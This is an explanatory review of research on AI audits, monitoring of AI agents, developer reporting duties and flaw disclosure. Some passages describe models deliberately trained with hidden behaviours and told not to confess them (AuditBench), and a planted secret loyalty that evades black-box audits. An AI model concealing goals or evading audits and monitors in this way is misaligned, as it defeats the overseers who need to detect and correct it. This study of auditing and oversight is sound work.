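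### Interpretability

Most ambitiously, interpretability might show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals across many conversations. With white-box access, the auditor could train a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell which kind of user was speaking. If the classifier failed, the model would probably have no way to adjust its answers to the user's politics.

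If the classifier succeeds, the model represents the user's politics but may not use them. Auditors would be reassured only if the classifier failed, which would seldom happen because any capable model is likely to represent something the user has said outright. Even then, they would have to rule out that the classifier was too weak.

The supporting evidence came mostly from narrow studies. Researchers had found internal representations of space, time and truth, had used interpretability to find new ways to make models fail, and had worked out how small networks perform simple tasks. Casper and his co-authors also mentioned sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activations into separate, recognisable concepts. They admitted that nobody could yet explain a state-of-the-art model in detail, and that researchers often judged interpretability methods by intuition because there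 were few practical benchmarks.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have now built one such benchmark, *AuditBench*, and its results are less encouraging. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then tried to identify each behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Sparse autoencoders helped with a few models but made little difference overall. The highest success rates, between 52% and 58%, came from black-box tools in which another AI wrote a wide range of prompts.

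These results are stronger evidence against current interpretability tools than against white-box access in general. The tools that performed best also needed unusual control over the model's input. One let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, and another had the model write the user's side of the conversation. A company could easily offer what it calls black-box access without allowing either.

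### What outside-the-box access adds

Documents and data can show an auditor where to look. If they show that a company trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor can test for the biases that group might introduce. Internal test results show what the company has already checked, so the auditor can test something else. Code also saves time, because the settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months to work out. Without it, an auditor may get a poor result and mistake it for a limit of the model.

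Training data can also reveal problems that queries would probably miss. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2021) found hateful and sexual material in a widely used collection of images and captions, and David Thiel (2023) found images of child abuse in another. With access to the data, auditors could also check for deliberate contamination and the use of copyrighted works. Both studies examined collections that anyone could download, so they don't show how a company would respond to a request for its private data.

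Casper and colleagues also expected documentation to change developers' behaviour. A company that has to record why it chose one design over another, and how it responded to a worrying test result, has more reason to be careful. This is plausible, but they supported it with research on accountability in general and did not measure the effect at an AI company.

Auditors sometimes need help from the developer's engineers. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, evaluated an Anthropic model before the paper appeared. Anthropic later said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, because getting the best performance out of a model takes skills found mostly inside AI companies. A low score in an outside test may therefore reflect the tester's inexperience. But a developer that gives a lot of help also gains influence over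 the audit, and Casper and his co-authors did not solve that problem.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" did not claim that access alone makes an audit rigorous, since auditors also need the resources and independence set out in ASPIRE. An audit may still be too narrow. Early outside audits of GPT-4 focused on dangerous capabilities and did not appear to cover misinformation, discrimination or effects on democracy. A company can also keep changing a product after the audit, and the paper compared auditing such a product to testing a "black cloud" instead of a black box.

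### Safeguards against leaks

A company whose weights leak may lose trade secrets and can no longer prevent misuse of the model. Casper and colleagues thought technical, physical and legal safeguards could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level companies already accept in their ordinary work. This comparison is a judgement, because they didn't estimate either risk.

The technical safeguard is de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights on the company's servers, much as ASPIRE had proposed. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then send the tests to the company to run on the real model and data. Auditors could adapt their methods freely without handling the real model.

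Keeping the weights on the server does not guarantee their safety. If an auditor can see both an activation and the result of multiplying it by a weight, dividing the second by the first gives the weight. With enough such results, someone could reconstruct part of the model. On the other hand, a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share. Someone would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe, and Casper and his co-authors did not say who. They described designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

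Alternatively, auditors can work in a secure room at the company, with full access to the model but no means of taking it away. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, though its inspectors have the backing of international agreements, while an AI auditor may be present only by invitation. On-site AI audits would be more flexible than audits through an interface, but also more expensive, because the auditors have to travel. Companies rely on confidentiality agreements to stop employees from leaking secrets, and it's unclear whether they could enforce these as effectively against visitors.

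The proposed legal safeguards were modeled on financial auditing. Accountants see sensitive information under contracts that specify how they must handle it. In the United States, they must also follow common professional standards and rules on conflicts of interest, and government agencies can punish violations. AI auditing had no comparable system. Penalties also come only after a violation, and courts cannot recall model weights that have already spread across the internet.

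Casper and colleagues pointed out that developers already run a similar risk with their own staff, who often leave for competitors and take their knowledge with them. An auditor might be less dangerous than a departing researcher. This is a good answer to concerns about trade secrets but a less convincing one to concerns about stolen weights, because every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another target.

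### Cen and Alur's case for a black-box minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Cen and Alur presented it four months after FAccT at another ACM conference, on equity and access in algorithms, in San Luis Potosí, Mexico. The paper builds on *Auditing AI*, a blog post by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues that compares four kinds of information an auditor might see, including training data.

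Cen and Alur argued that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum. They thought it struck a good balance between trade secrets, data privacy, standardisation and efficiency. Queries don't require a company to reveal its code or weights, or the personal information in its training data. An auditor can put the same questions to systems with very different designs, and repeat them after an update, without first learning how each system works.

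The first two advantages are only partial. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train competing models on the answers.

Cen and Alur also proposed treating an audit as a hypothesis test, and drew parallels with legal procedure. In a hypothesis test, an initial assumption stands unless the evidence against it is strong, much as a criminal court presumes a defendant innocent. The choice of assumption determines who has the burden of proof.

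Suppose a company claims that its model fails on no more than one request in 1,000, and an auditor sends it 10,000 typical requests. A model exactly at the limit would fail about ten times. If the auditor presumes the claim is true, and rejects it only on evidence that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, rejection requires at least 16 failures. If the company has to prove its claim by the same standard, the model can fail no more than four times. If there are five to 15 failures, the outcome depends on the starting assumption. Looking inside the model would not show which assumption is fairer, because that is a question for lawmakers.

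Queries work well for testing claims about how often something happens. They work badly for claims about the worst case, such as a limit on a system's maximum loss (its largest error on any input). One bad answer is enough to disprove such a claim, but queries can't prove it, however many good answers they return.

### Where the two papers disagree

Black-box access can be the minimum for an audit and still be insufficient, so the two headline conclusions are compatible. Cen and Alur also suggested a way to decide how much more access an auditor should have. Part of the apparent conflict comes from different ideas of what an audit involves. Cen and Alur took it to mean comparing a system with criteria set in advance, while Casper and colleagues also included searching for dangers nobody has specified, which is closer to red-teaming.

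Later research has confirmed that these tasks have different requirements. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) offers a way to measure unfairness in language models with few queries, and treats auditing as the estimation of a metric "rather than failure discovery". Goyal and colleagues found that seeing inside a model helped little when they measured a gap between two groups, but helped a lot when they tried to catch a developer reporting false responses.

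The main disagreement is over how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur counted the protection of trade secrets as a reason to start with queries, and asked what would justify going further. Casper and his co-authors thought that safeguards could protect the secrets and that companies would try to give no more than black-box access if that were the minimum. They were also more worried that a company could use a favourable black-box audit to reassure the public about risks the auditors had no means of examining.

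For frontier models, the strength of the argument for deeper access depends on what the developer claims. Auditors can use queries to check a claim that a model refuses 99% of a defined set of dangerous requests. The argument is much stronger when the developer claims that even a determined expert could not get serious help with a biological weapon, because that claim is about the model's worst-case behavior. Hidden loyalties pose a similar problem. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box tests failed to detect a loyalty that researchers had planted in a model unless the auditors knew whom it served. White-box access would give auditors more ways to look, but current tools can't prove that a model has no such loyalty or dangerous ability.

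## 2024 to 2026: tracking AI agents in use

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed ways to follow agents after release. They argued that tests before release miss what happens later, when users fine-tune a model, connect it to other software or give it new instructions. They used "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, where, how and why, including agents that a company uses only in-house. The paper appeared at FAccT in June 2024 alongside the one on black-box access, and five of its 12 authors worked on both.

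Suppose a woman asks an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for no more than €600. The agent pays a non-refundable €4,000 to a fake hotel website. She complains to her bank, and an investigator has to find out what happened.

Several companies may each have part of the information needed to track an agent. The deployer, which runs the agent and offers it to customers, can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a bank sees only a request for payment.

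### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a mark that the deployer attaches to an agent's outputs. On an image it could be a watermark, and on a payment request a line in the header. The deployer has to decide which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. It can also link to an "agent card". Chan and colleagues' list of possible contents includes:

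- safety test results and past incidents for the underlying system
- the particular agent's goal, tools and permissions
- the user, the developers and the company supplying the computing power

If the Lisbon payment carried only an identifier, the investigator could tell that software had made it, rather than the customer or a card thief. A full agent card would also show whom to ask and whether the agent had permission to spend money, but not why the agent chose that website.

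In real-time monitoring, the deployer's software checks the agent's actions as they happen and can block or pause them. Chan and colleagues compared this to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud. A spending limit could have held the €4,000 payment until the customer approved it. But the checks have to be immediate, so they work best for clear rules and obvious anomalies. A payment of €590 to the same fake hotel would probably have gone through. Monitoring many agents together might still catch the fraud, for example if 300 of them paid the same unknown hotel in one afternoon.

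Monitoring may leave an investigator with very little evidence, because the deployer doesn't need to store what it checks. This benefits customers with confidential data. Some cloud companies already offered language models with a promise not to keep logs, while still checking for abuse. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours, so they might have been gone by the time an investigator asked for them.

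Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs, and sometimes of its memory and written reasoning. The deployer can keep the fullest log, while the bank and the website can record their own dealings with the agent. The investigator could use the deployer's log to trace, in order, the customer's instruction, the pages the agent visited and the payment. That could show whether the customer mistyped her budget, the agent ignored it, or the website supplied false information. If the agent had started a second agent to compare hotels, the investigator would need the second agent's log too.

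Of the three measures, logs give the best evidence of what went wrong, although any written reasoning in them may be unreliable. Logs are also the only measure suited to slow harms, such as a bias in hiring agents that becomes visible only across many companies. Catching such harms would require keeping the logs long after the agents had stopped running.

### When users run their own agents

All of this depends on a deployer running the agent. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. But a customer can download a model and run an agent on her own computer. The table compares the two situations in the Lisbon case.

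| Measure | A company runs the agent | The customer runs it herself |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company attaches it and can supply the agent card | It exists only if she or her software adds it |
| Real-time monitoring | The company can check every action, and the bank can check payments | The bank can check payments |
| Activity log | The company can keep the whole sequence; the bank and website can keep their parts | Her computer has the whole sequence if her software saved it; the bank and website can keep their parts |

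Chan and colleagues looked for other companies that could fill the gap. Firms that rent out computing power could notice very large deployments and ask the customer for proof that visibility measures were in place, but they would not notice one agent booking a trip. Banks and other service providers have more influence over small users because they could refuse requests from agents without an identifier.

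### Privacy and concentrated power

If people use agents for most of their affairs, records about the agents will also contain information about the people. The Lisbon log would show where the customer planned to sleep and when she would be away from home. Chan and colleagues warned that agents may be easier to watch than humans, since so much of their activity passes through deployers, and that governments or deployers could abuse this visibility. They suggested collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and giving each party the least data it needs. For example, a government might receive only totals, while an investigator who showed a compelling reason could request one customer's log.

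The risks grow when the measures extend to agents that people run themselves. A handful of companies dominate rented computing power, so if they monitored their customers, they would monitor much of society. If banks and airlines accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would be under pressure to use those deployers, even if the deployers kept excessive logs or their agents worked badly in the customer's language. This is the paper's hardest trade-off, because refusing service to uncertified agents is also its most practical way to reach small, privately run ones.

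Chan and colleagues proposed starting with voluntary standards and free software that lets anyone add an identifier. An independent body could certify the identifiers, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites. Governments could require identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or count compliance in a user's favour when deciding legal liability. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption of any measure, and they did not estimate what the measures would cost or how much harm they would prevent.

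*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, AIES 2025) found that record-keeping can also change how people work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with many kinds of algorithmic systems, not specifically AI agents. They started from Agre's 1993 theory that someone has to reorganise an activity into steps that computers can record before computers can track it. They argued that the same happens when an organisation keeps records so that others can hold it to account.

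Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were positive, such as colleagues becoming more careful. But 47 said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, compared with 31 who mentioned legal compliance. One described an "Orwellian feeling" at work. Another 23 reported that employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping, and one described staff tampering with records before an audit.

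The respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are rough. The survey still gives reason to doubt that logs will be a neutral by-product of using agents. If the Lisbon booking had been for a business trip, the employer's log of the agent would also have recorded what the employee was doing.

### What counts as an agent

Any rule that agents must carry identifiers needs a definition of an agent. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argued at AIES that the word had become too loose for research or policy. Two papers at the same AI conference had used it differently, one for a set of language models that make medical decisions and the other for programs that learn to play hide-and-seek. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become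 a "noise term".

Bent would reserve the word "agent" for systems that have a lasting, measurable effect on their surroundings, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of their surroundings from one interaction to the next. A basic chatbot would not qualify. Bent rates qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy. Bent rated a personal assistant that books travel as threshold on learning and intermediate on the other four.

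Some researchers prefer a broad term because it leaves room for new ideas. Bent replied that the breadth now hinders discussion more than it helps, and that the five ratings keep some flexibility. The ratings describe systems more precisely, but a regulator deciding which ones to track would also have to consider how much harm each could do. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, counts as an agent on this scheme, with the same ratings as the travel assistant for autonomy and consistency over time. Bent also acknowledged that the ratings were qualitative and that the field needed measurable standards. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still describes the term as lacking a widely accepted definition.

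### Two indexes of agents on the market

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used the four characteristics from Chan's 2023 paper as criteria to select 67 systems available in 2024. It came out as a preprint in February 2025. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the peer-reviewed proceedings of FAccT, which met in Montréal in June 2026.

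For the 2025 index, Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and selected 30. To count as an agent, a candidate had to be able to work with little oversight, pursue broad goals, make changes on a computer and handle varied tasks. To be selected, it also had to be prominent by at least one measure, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. The 30 selected are 12 chat applications, five agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 products for automating business tasks. The index leaves out agents that companies use only internally.

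The researchers looked for public information on 45 points about each agent, in six categories:

- Product overview, such as release date and price
- Company and accountability, including governance documents
- Technical capabilities, such as the underlying model and tools
- Autonomy and control, including when the agent needs approval and how to stop it
- Ecosystem interaction, such as how the agent identifies itself to websites
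- Safety and evaluation, including internal and third-party tests

The researchers did not test the agents. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common in safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23. The researchers counted such testing as documented for only three agents: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The other four include Anthropic's Claude Code, whose entry cites an outside benchmark in the documentation for the underlying model.

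An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and planning as well as its model, so testing the model alone is not enough. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Companies may have tested the other nine without publishing the results.

| | 2024 index | 2025 index |
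|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Points of information per system | 33 | 45 |
| Published safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Published internal safety results | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Public information on third-party testing | 6 (9%) | 7 (23%), of which 3 documented |

The higher percentages in 2025 are not good evidence that developers had become more open. Casper and colleagues had included 18 academic projects, while the later selection criteria favoured large companies. Also, only nine points of information stayed the same.

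The 2025 index also partly shows how widely the measures proposed at FAccT in 2024 had been adopted. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent told people by default that they were dealing with an AI. The developers of seven agents published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise the agent. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their source. Ten agents gave users a detailed record of their actions, but none of the 45 points covers how long the deployer keeps its own logs or who else may see them.

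Whether anything would have stopped the Lisbon payment depended on the product. ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet carried on by itself once the user had started it. Even with a complete log, the investigator might struggle to decide which company was responsible. Apart from the frontier developers and the Chinese companies, most makers of these agents rely on another company's model, and some leave the final set-up to their customers. HubSpot, for example, sells a product that businesses use to build their own agents, without being able to foresee every use they will make of it. Those businesses, in turn, have no way to inspect the underlying model.

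## October 2024: what developers should report and how outsiders should report flaws

An index of agents can record only what companies choose to publish. At AIES in San Jose in October 2024, three papers proposed firmer reporting arrangements. One proposed that developers report confidentially to governments, competitors and independent experts, and another that they publish standard reports. The third covered how people who find a flaw in a model should report it to the company that made it.

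To compare them, suppose a pharmacist in Mombasa asks a chatbot, in Swahili, how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 10 kilograms. It recommends a single dose of 600 milligrams. A single dose for that weight should be about 150 milligrams, so the child would get a whole day's medicine at once. The chatbot gives the right answer when asked in English.

### Confidential reports to governments, rivals and experts

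Governments often know too little about frontier models to regulate them well. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not address general-purpose models. Public records of AI failures helped only a little. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm done by released systems, but it left out near misses and dangers that developers had found in their own tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give the missing information to people who could act on it.

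| Information | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods, computing power, current and planned training runs, uses of the model | Governments |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, accidents, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, screening of staff and customers, and cases where these failed | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

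If the pharmacist caught the error before any child took the medicine, the company would report a near miss. Other developers would learn what the chatbot had advised, though not how the company had designed or trained its model, and could check their own models for the same mistake.

This split is the main protection for trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues added a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute reports receive them, so that none can benefit from rivals' reports without sharing their own. To protect developers' reputations, the reports could name the company only in the version sent to governments, and not in the one sent to competitors and experts, although the kind of test described might still reveal which company it was.

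The categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability. Kolt and his co-authors drew up sample lists for cybersecurity and biology but did not offer a precise rule.

In their biology list, Kolt and colleagues handled trade secrets more carefully than dangerous details. Only governments would see which biological papers and datasets a model was trained on, but governments, competitors and outside experts would all see the results of tests on whether it could explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. Kolt and colleagues required secure channels and experts who could keep secrets, and suggested that a developer might tell only some government bodies about the most sensitive capabilities. They also warned that recipients might misuse what they learned. They left open the difficult question of how much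 detail a rival company needs to protect the public.

The scheme could be voluntary or part of a law. In the voluntary version, developers would run their own tests and write their own reports. To make their commitment credible, they could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith. A law could add penalties for false reports and auditors to detect them. It could also protect companies from liability for what they disclosed, because a company that must hand over bad test results has a reason to run fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues did not settle whether reports would be due at a fixed time before release or once a model reached some level of capability. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the co-authors, so people at a company that would have to file such reports helped design them.

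### Public reports with standard questions

Social media companies had already tried public reporting. In 2010 Google began to publish counts of government requests to remove content or hand over information about users, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had issued similar reports. But the companies decided what to count and how, which made comparison difficult, and new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then fell steeply. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, wanted AI developers to adopt a better version while their industry was still young. ("Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model.)

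They based their design on six principles. The better social media reports already followed three of them by putting everything in one place, organising it around specific questions and giving readers enough context to interpret it. They didn't follow the other three, which call for outsiders to choose the questions, every company to use the same format, and each company to explain how it arrived at its figures.

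The last of these matters a great deal for test results. Bommasani and colleagues cited Google's comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Gemini had 32 worked examples and reasoned step by step before answering, while GPT-4 had five examples and answered directly. Anyone who saw only the scores could mistake a difference in method for a difference between models. Figures on misuse have a similar problem, since a company can easily count the violations it catches but must check a random sample of conversations to estimate how many it misses.

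The questions came from the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard the same researchers launched in October 2023. Of these, 32 concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 33 concern the model itself and its tests, and 35 concern how people get and use it. An auditor with outside-the-box access would see much of this information, but here everyone could read it.

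They also checked how many of the 100 indicators matched something that governments already required, requested or were considering in February 2024.

| Policy | Status in February 2024 | Who gets the information | Matching indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Negotiated, mandatory | Public, companies, government | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Proposed, mandatory | Public | 20 |
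| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary | Public | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | Voluntary | Public, companies | 9 |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Public | 7 |
| US executive order on AI | In effect, mandatory | Government | 5 |

Together the six policies matched 43 indicators. The other 57, including all those on the people who label and write training data, were not covered by any of the policies. Where the policies did match an indicator, they were often vague. Several, for instance, called for developers to describe a model's limitations but not to demonstrate them. Bommasani and colleagues argued that one detailed report could satisfy several governments and save developers some work.

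A developer could still leave an answer blank because of cost, legal risk or competition. Bommasani and colleagues asked only that it keep the empty field in the report and, if possible, give a reason, as OpenAI had done when it withheld the size and training data of GPT-4. Industry practice was so far from what they wanted that they had to combine answers from nine developers to make one example report, and 18 of the 100 fields were still empty. Outsiders might also be unable to check whether a completed report was true, since social media companies had rarely given them enough access to verify their figures. The pharmacist might learn from such a report whether the company had tested medical answers in Swahili, but she would have to trust the company about the results.

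### Why software bug reports are a poor model for AI

Software companies have about 30 years' experience with outsiders reporting security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the company first, gives it time to fix the problem (often 90 days) and then publishes. This lets the company act before criminals do and helps the researcher show good faith if lawyers become involved. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs a public catalogue that numbers each known flaw. A US government database then adds the products affected, the type of weakness and its severity.

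The pharmacist's discovery doesn't fit this system, because the catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The chatbot gave a dangerous answer without anyone attacking it.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, described several deeper differences between flaws in machine-learning models and flaws in ordinary software. People expect a model to make some mistakes. One junk email that slips past a spam filter is hardly worth reporting, but a reliable way to get past the filter is. For most errors, the reporter therefore needs statistics on how often they happen, though for a few a single case is too many. A developer may also have to retrain a model to fix a flaw, where a software company would correct a line of code. If a company runs the model on its own servers,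 it can change the model without telling users, and then nobody can reproduce the flaw.

The same behaviour can be a fault in one product and normal in another. A model sold for writing fiction should be able to produce villains' speeches that would be alarming from a customer-service bot. Cattell and colleagues therefore defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under this definition, whether a report is valid depends on what the developer has said about its model.

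### One flaw from discovery to settlement

The procedure starts with the model card, a developer's description of a model. Cattell and colleagues wanted the card to cover the complete product, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the developer would state the product's purpose and, as far as possible, measurable standards for it. Under "scope", it would list known problems that it did not expect to fix within a year. For example, the developer might promise in the chatbot's card that health information will be equally accurate in 40 languages, including Swahili.

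The pharmacist writes 200 questions about children's doses and asks each in both languages. The chatbot recommends a dangerously high dose 18 times in Swahili and once in English. She fills in a standard form with details of the system, a description of the flaw and the sentence in the model card that the flaw contradicts. She marks the error as systematic, meaning it is more than an isolated slip, and attaches all 400 answers, including the correct ones. Software then asks the chatbot her questions again to confirm the problem.

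Next, the company checks whether the answers support her claim, and whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its intent. It could accept the report at this point, and Cattell and colleagues expected most cases to end in direct agreement between the two sides. In this case, the company rejects the report because it says her questions are not typical. It has reviewed 5,000 random health conversations in Swahili and found wrong doses in only 15 (0.3%).

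She appeals to a panel of independent adjudicators, which asks to see the company's data. The conversations are too private to show to her, but the panel can examine them. It finds that only 400 of the 5,000 people had asked about a child's dose and that all 15 errors were in their conversations, so the relevant error rate is 3.75%. The company's English records show one error in 400 such conversations, or 0.25%. The promise of equal accuracy was false, so the panel recognises the flaw.

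The flaw now gets an entry in a public catalogue modelled on the one for software flaws. The company stops the chatbot from giving children's doses in Swahili while it works on a fix. It also adds her questions to its internal tests and runs them automatically on later versions, because retraining can bring back an old mistake.

If the model card instead said "not for medical doses", the company could reject the report as out of scope. For such cases, Cattell and colleagues proposed a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it passes a set threshold, such as a certain share of users, even if the company never intended it. If the panel found that many people asked the chatbot about doses, it would weigh how serious and widespread the harm was and consult the company about technical limits. It could then recommend that the company accept the flaw, update the card or add a temporary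 safeguard, or it could decide that the public should know.

The procedure still depends heavily on the company. If a model card is vague, people reporting flaws have little to appeal to, and Cattell and colleagues noted that the card for one of Mistral's models was too sparse to use. At first, companies would also identify the common uses of their own models. The panel cannot force a company to hand over data or fix anything. Cattell and colleagues assumed that companies would want to hear about flaws before someone exploited them. That assumption is reasonable for a hole that lets thieves into a company's servers, but less safe for an error that mainly hurts Swahili-speaking families, who may never connect a child's illness to the chatbot.

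To test the procedure, they helped organise an event at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in August 2024. Under the plan, participants would get a detailed model card and be asked to submit statistically valid reports instead of single bad answers. The model's developer would respond, and independent experts would settle disputes.

### Reporting duties in law

In September 2025, California made some reporting compulsory by enacting SB 53, a frontier AI law that combines public and confidential reports. Developers must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in it and say what part third parties played. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they may put all of this in the system card they would have published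 anyway.

Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the qualifying incidents, including a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

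Every three months, large developers must send the same office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Much of this resembles what Kolt and colleagues wanted governments to receive. The state can share incident reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law does not include the exchange of safety information among developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

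New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and is due to take effect in January 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Swahili error, a wrong dose for one child, would not qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health, so an overdose might count, but only after it had hurt a child.

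### The Transparency Index after three editions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers the longest record of what companies disclose voluntarily. Its latest edition came out in December 2025.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Companies that sent in a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not requested |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 contacted |
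| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 contacted |

For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to answer the 100 questions themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes the companies' answers as rudimentary versions of the transparency reports that Bommasani and colleagues had proposed. Much of that year's rise in scores came from information that companies first made public in those answers.

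The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a loss of earlier progress, but it also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Some of the new questions are deliberately stricter. A company used to earn a point for almost any description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

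The companies' behaviour is better evidence of a retreat. The share that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, and Anthropic and Mistral both did so in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it then stopped, although its overall score was among the highest.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that such companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models. The scores also reflect how much effort a company put into its answers. They describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

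### Where an outsider can report a flaw today

Some companies already paid outsiders for reports of flaws when Cattell and colleagues wrote, but on narrow terms. OpenAI's programme covered faults in its infrastructure. Microsoft's excluded prompt injections, in which someone slips hostile instructions into a model's input, unless they exposed another user's private information. Neither programme was designed to handle a report that a model had given a wrong dose in Swahili.

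The 2025 index added questions on whether a company pays for reports of flaws in its model, explains how to submit them, and states its policy on legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, and one of those two was for a bounty programme.

A shared system has been slower to develop. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) called for coordination centres that would pass each report to everyone it concerned. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to all reports about cybersecurity. In June 2026, *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposed another reporting system and compared it with existing ones. It repeats the complaint from 2024 that the software catalogue has no precedent for many AI flaws, and adds that coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several companies'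 models. The pharmacist could face this problem if other chatbots had learned the same wrong dose from the same web pages.

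## 2024 to 2026: who should run audits

When a company reports on its own model, it chooses most of the evidence. A government can instead require companies to hire independent auditors. New York City did this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Three FAccT papers examined the results. They cover software that ranks job applicants, not frontier models, but they are the most direct evidence from FAccT or AIES of what happens when audits are compulsory.

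The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, then publish the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

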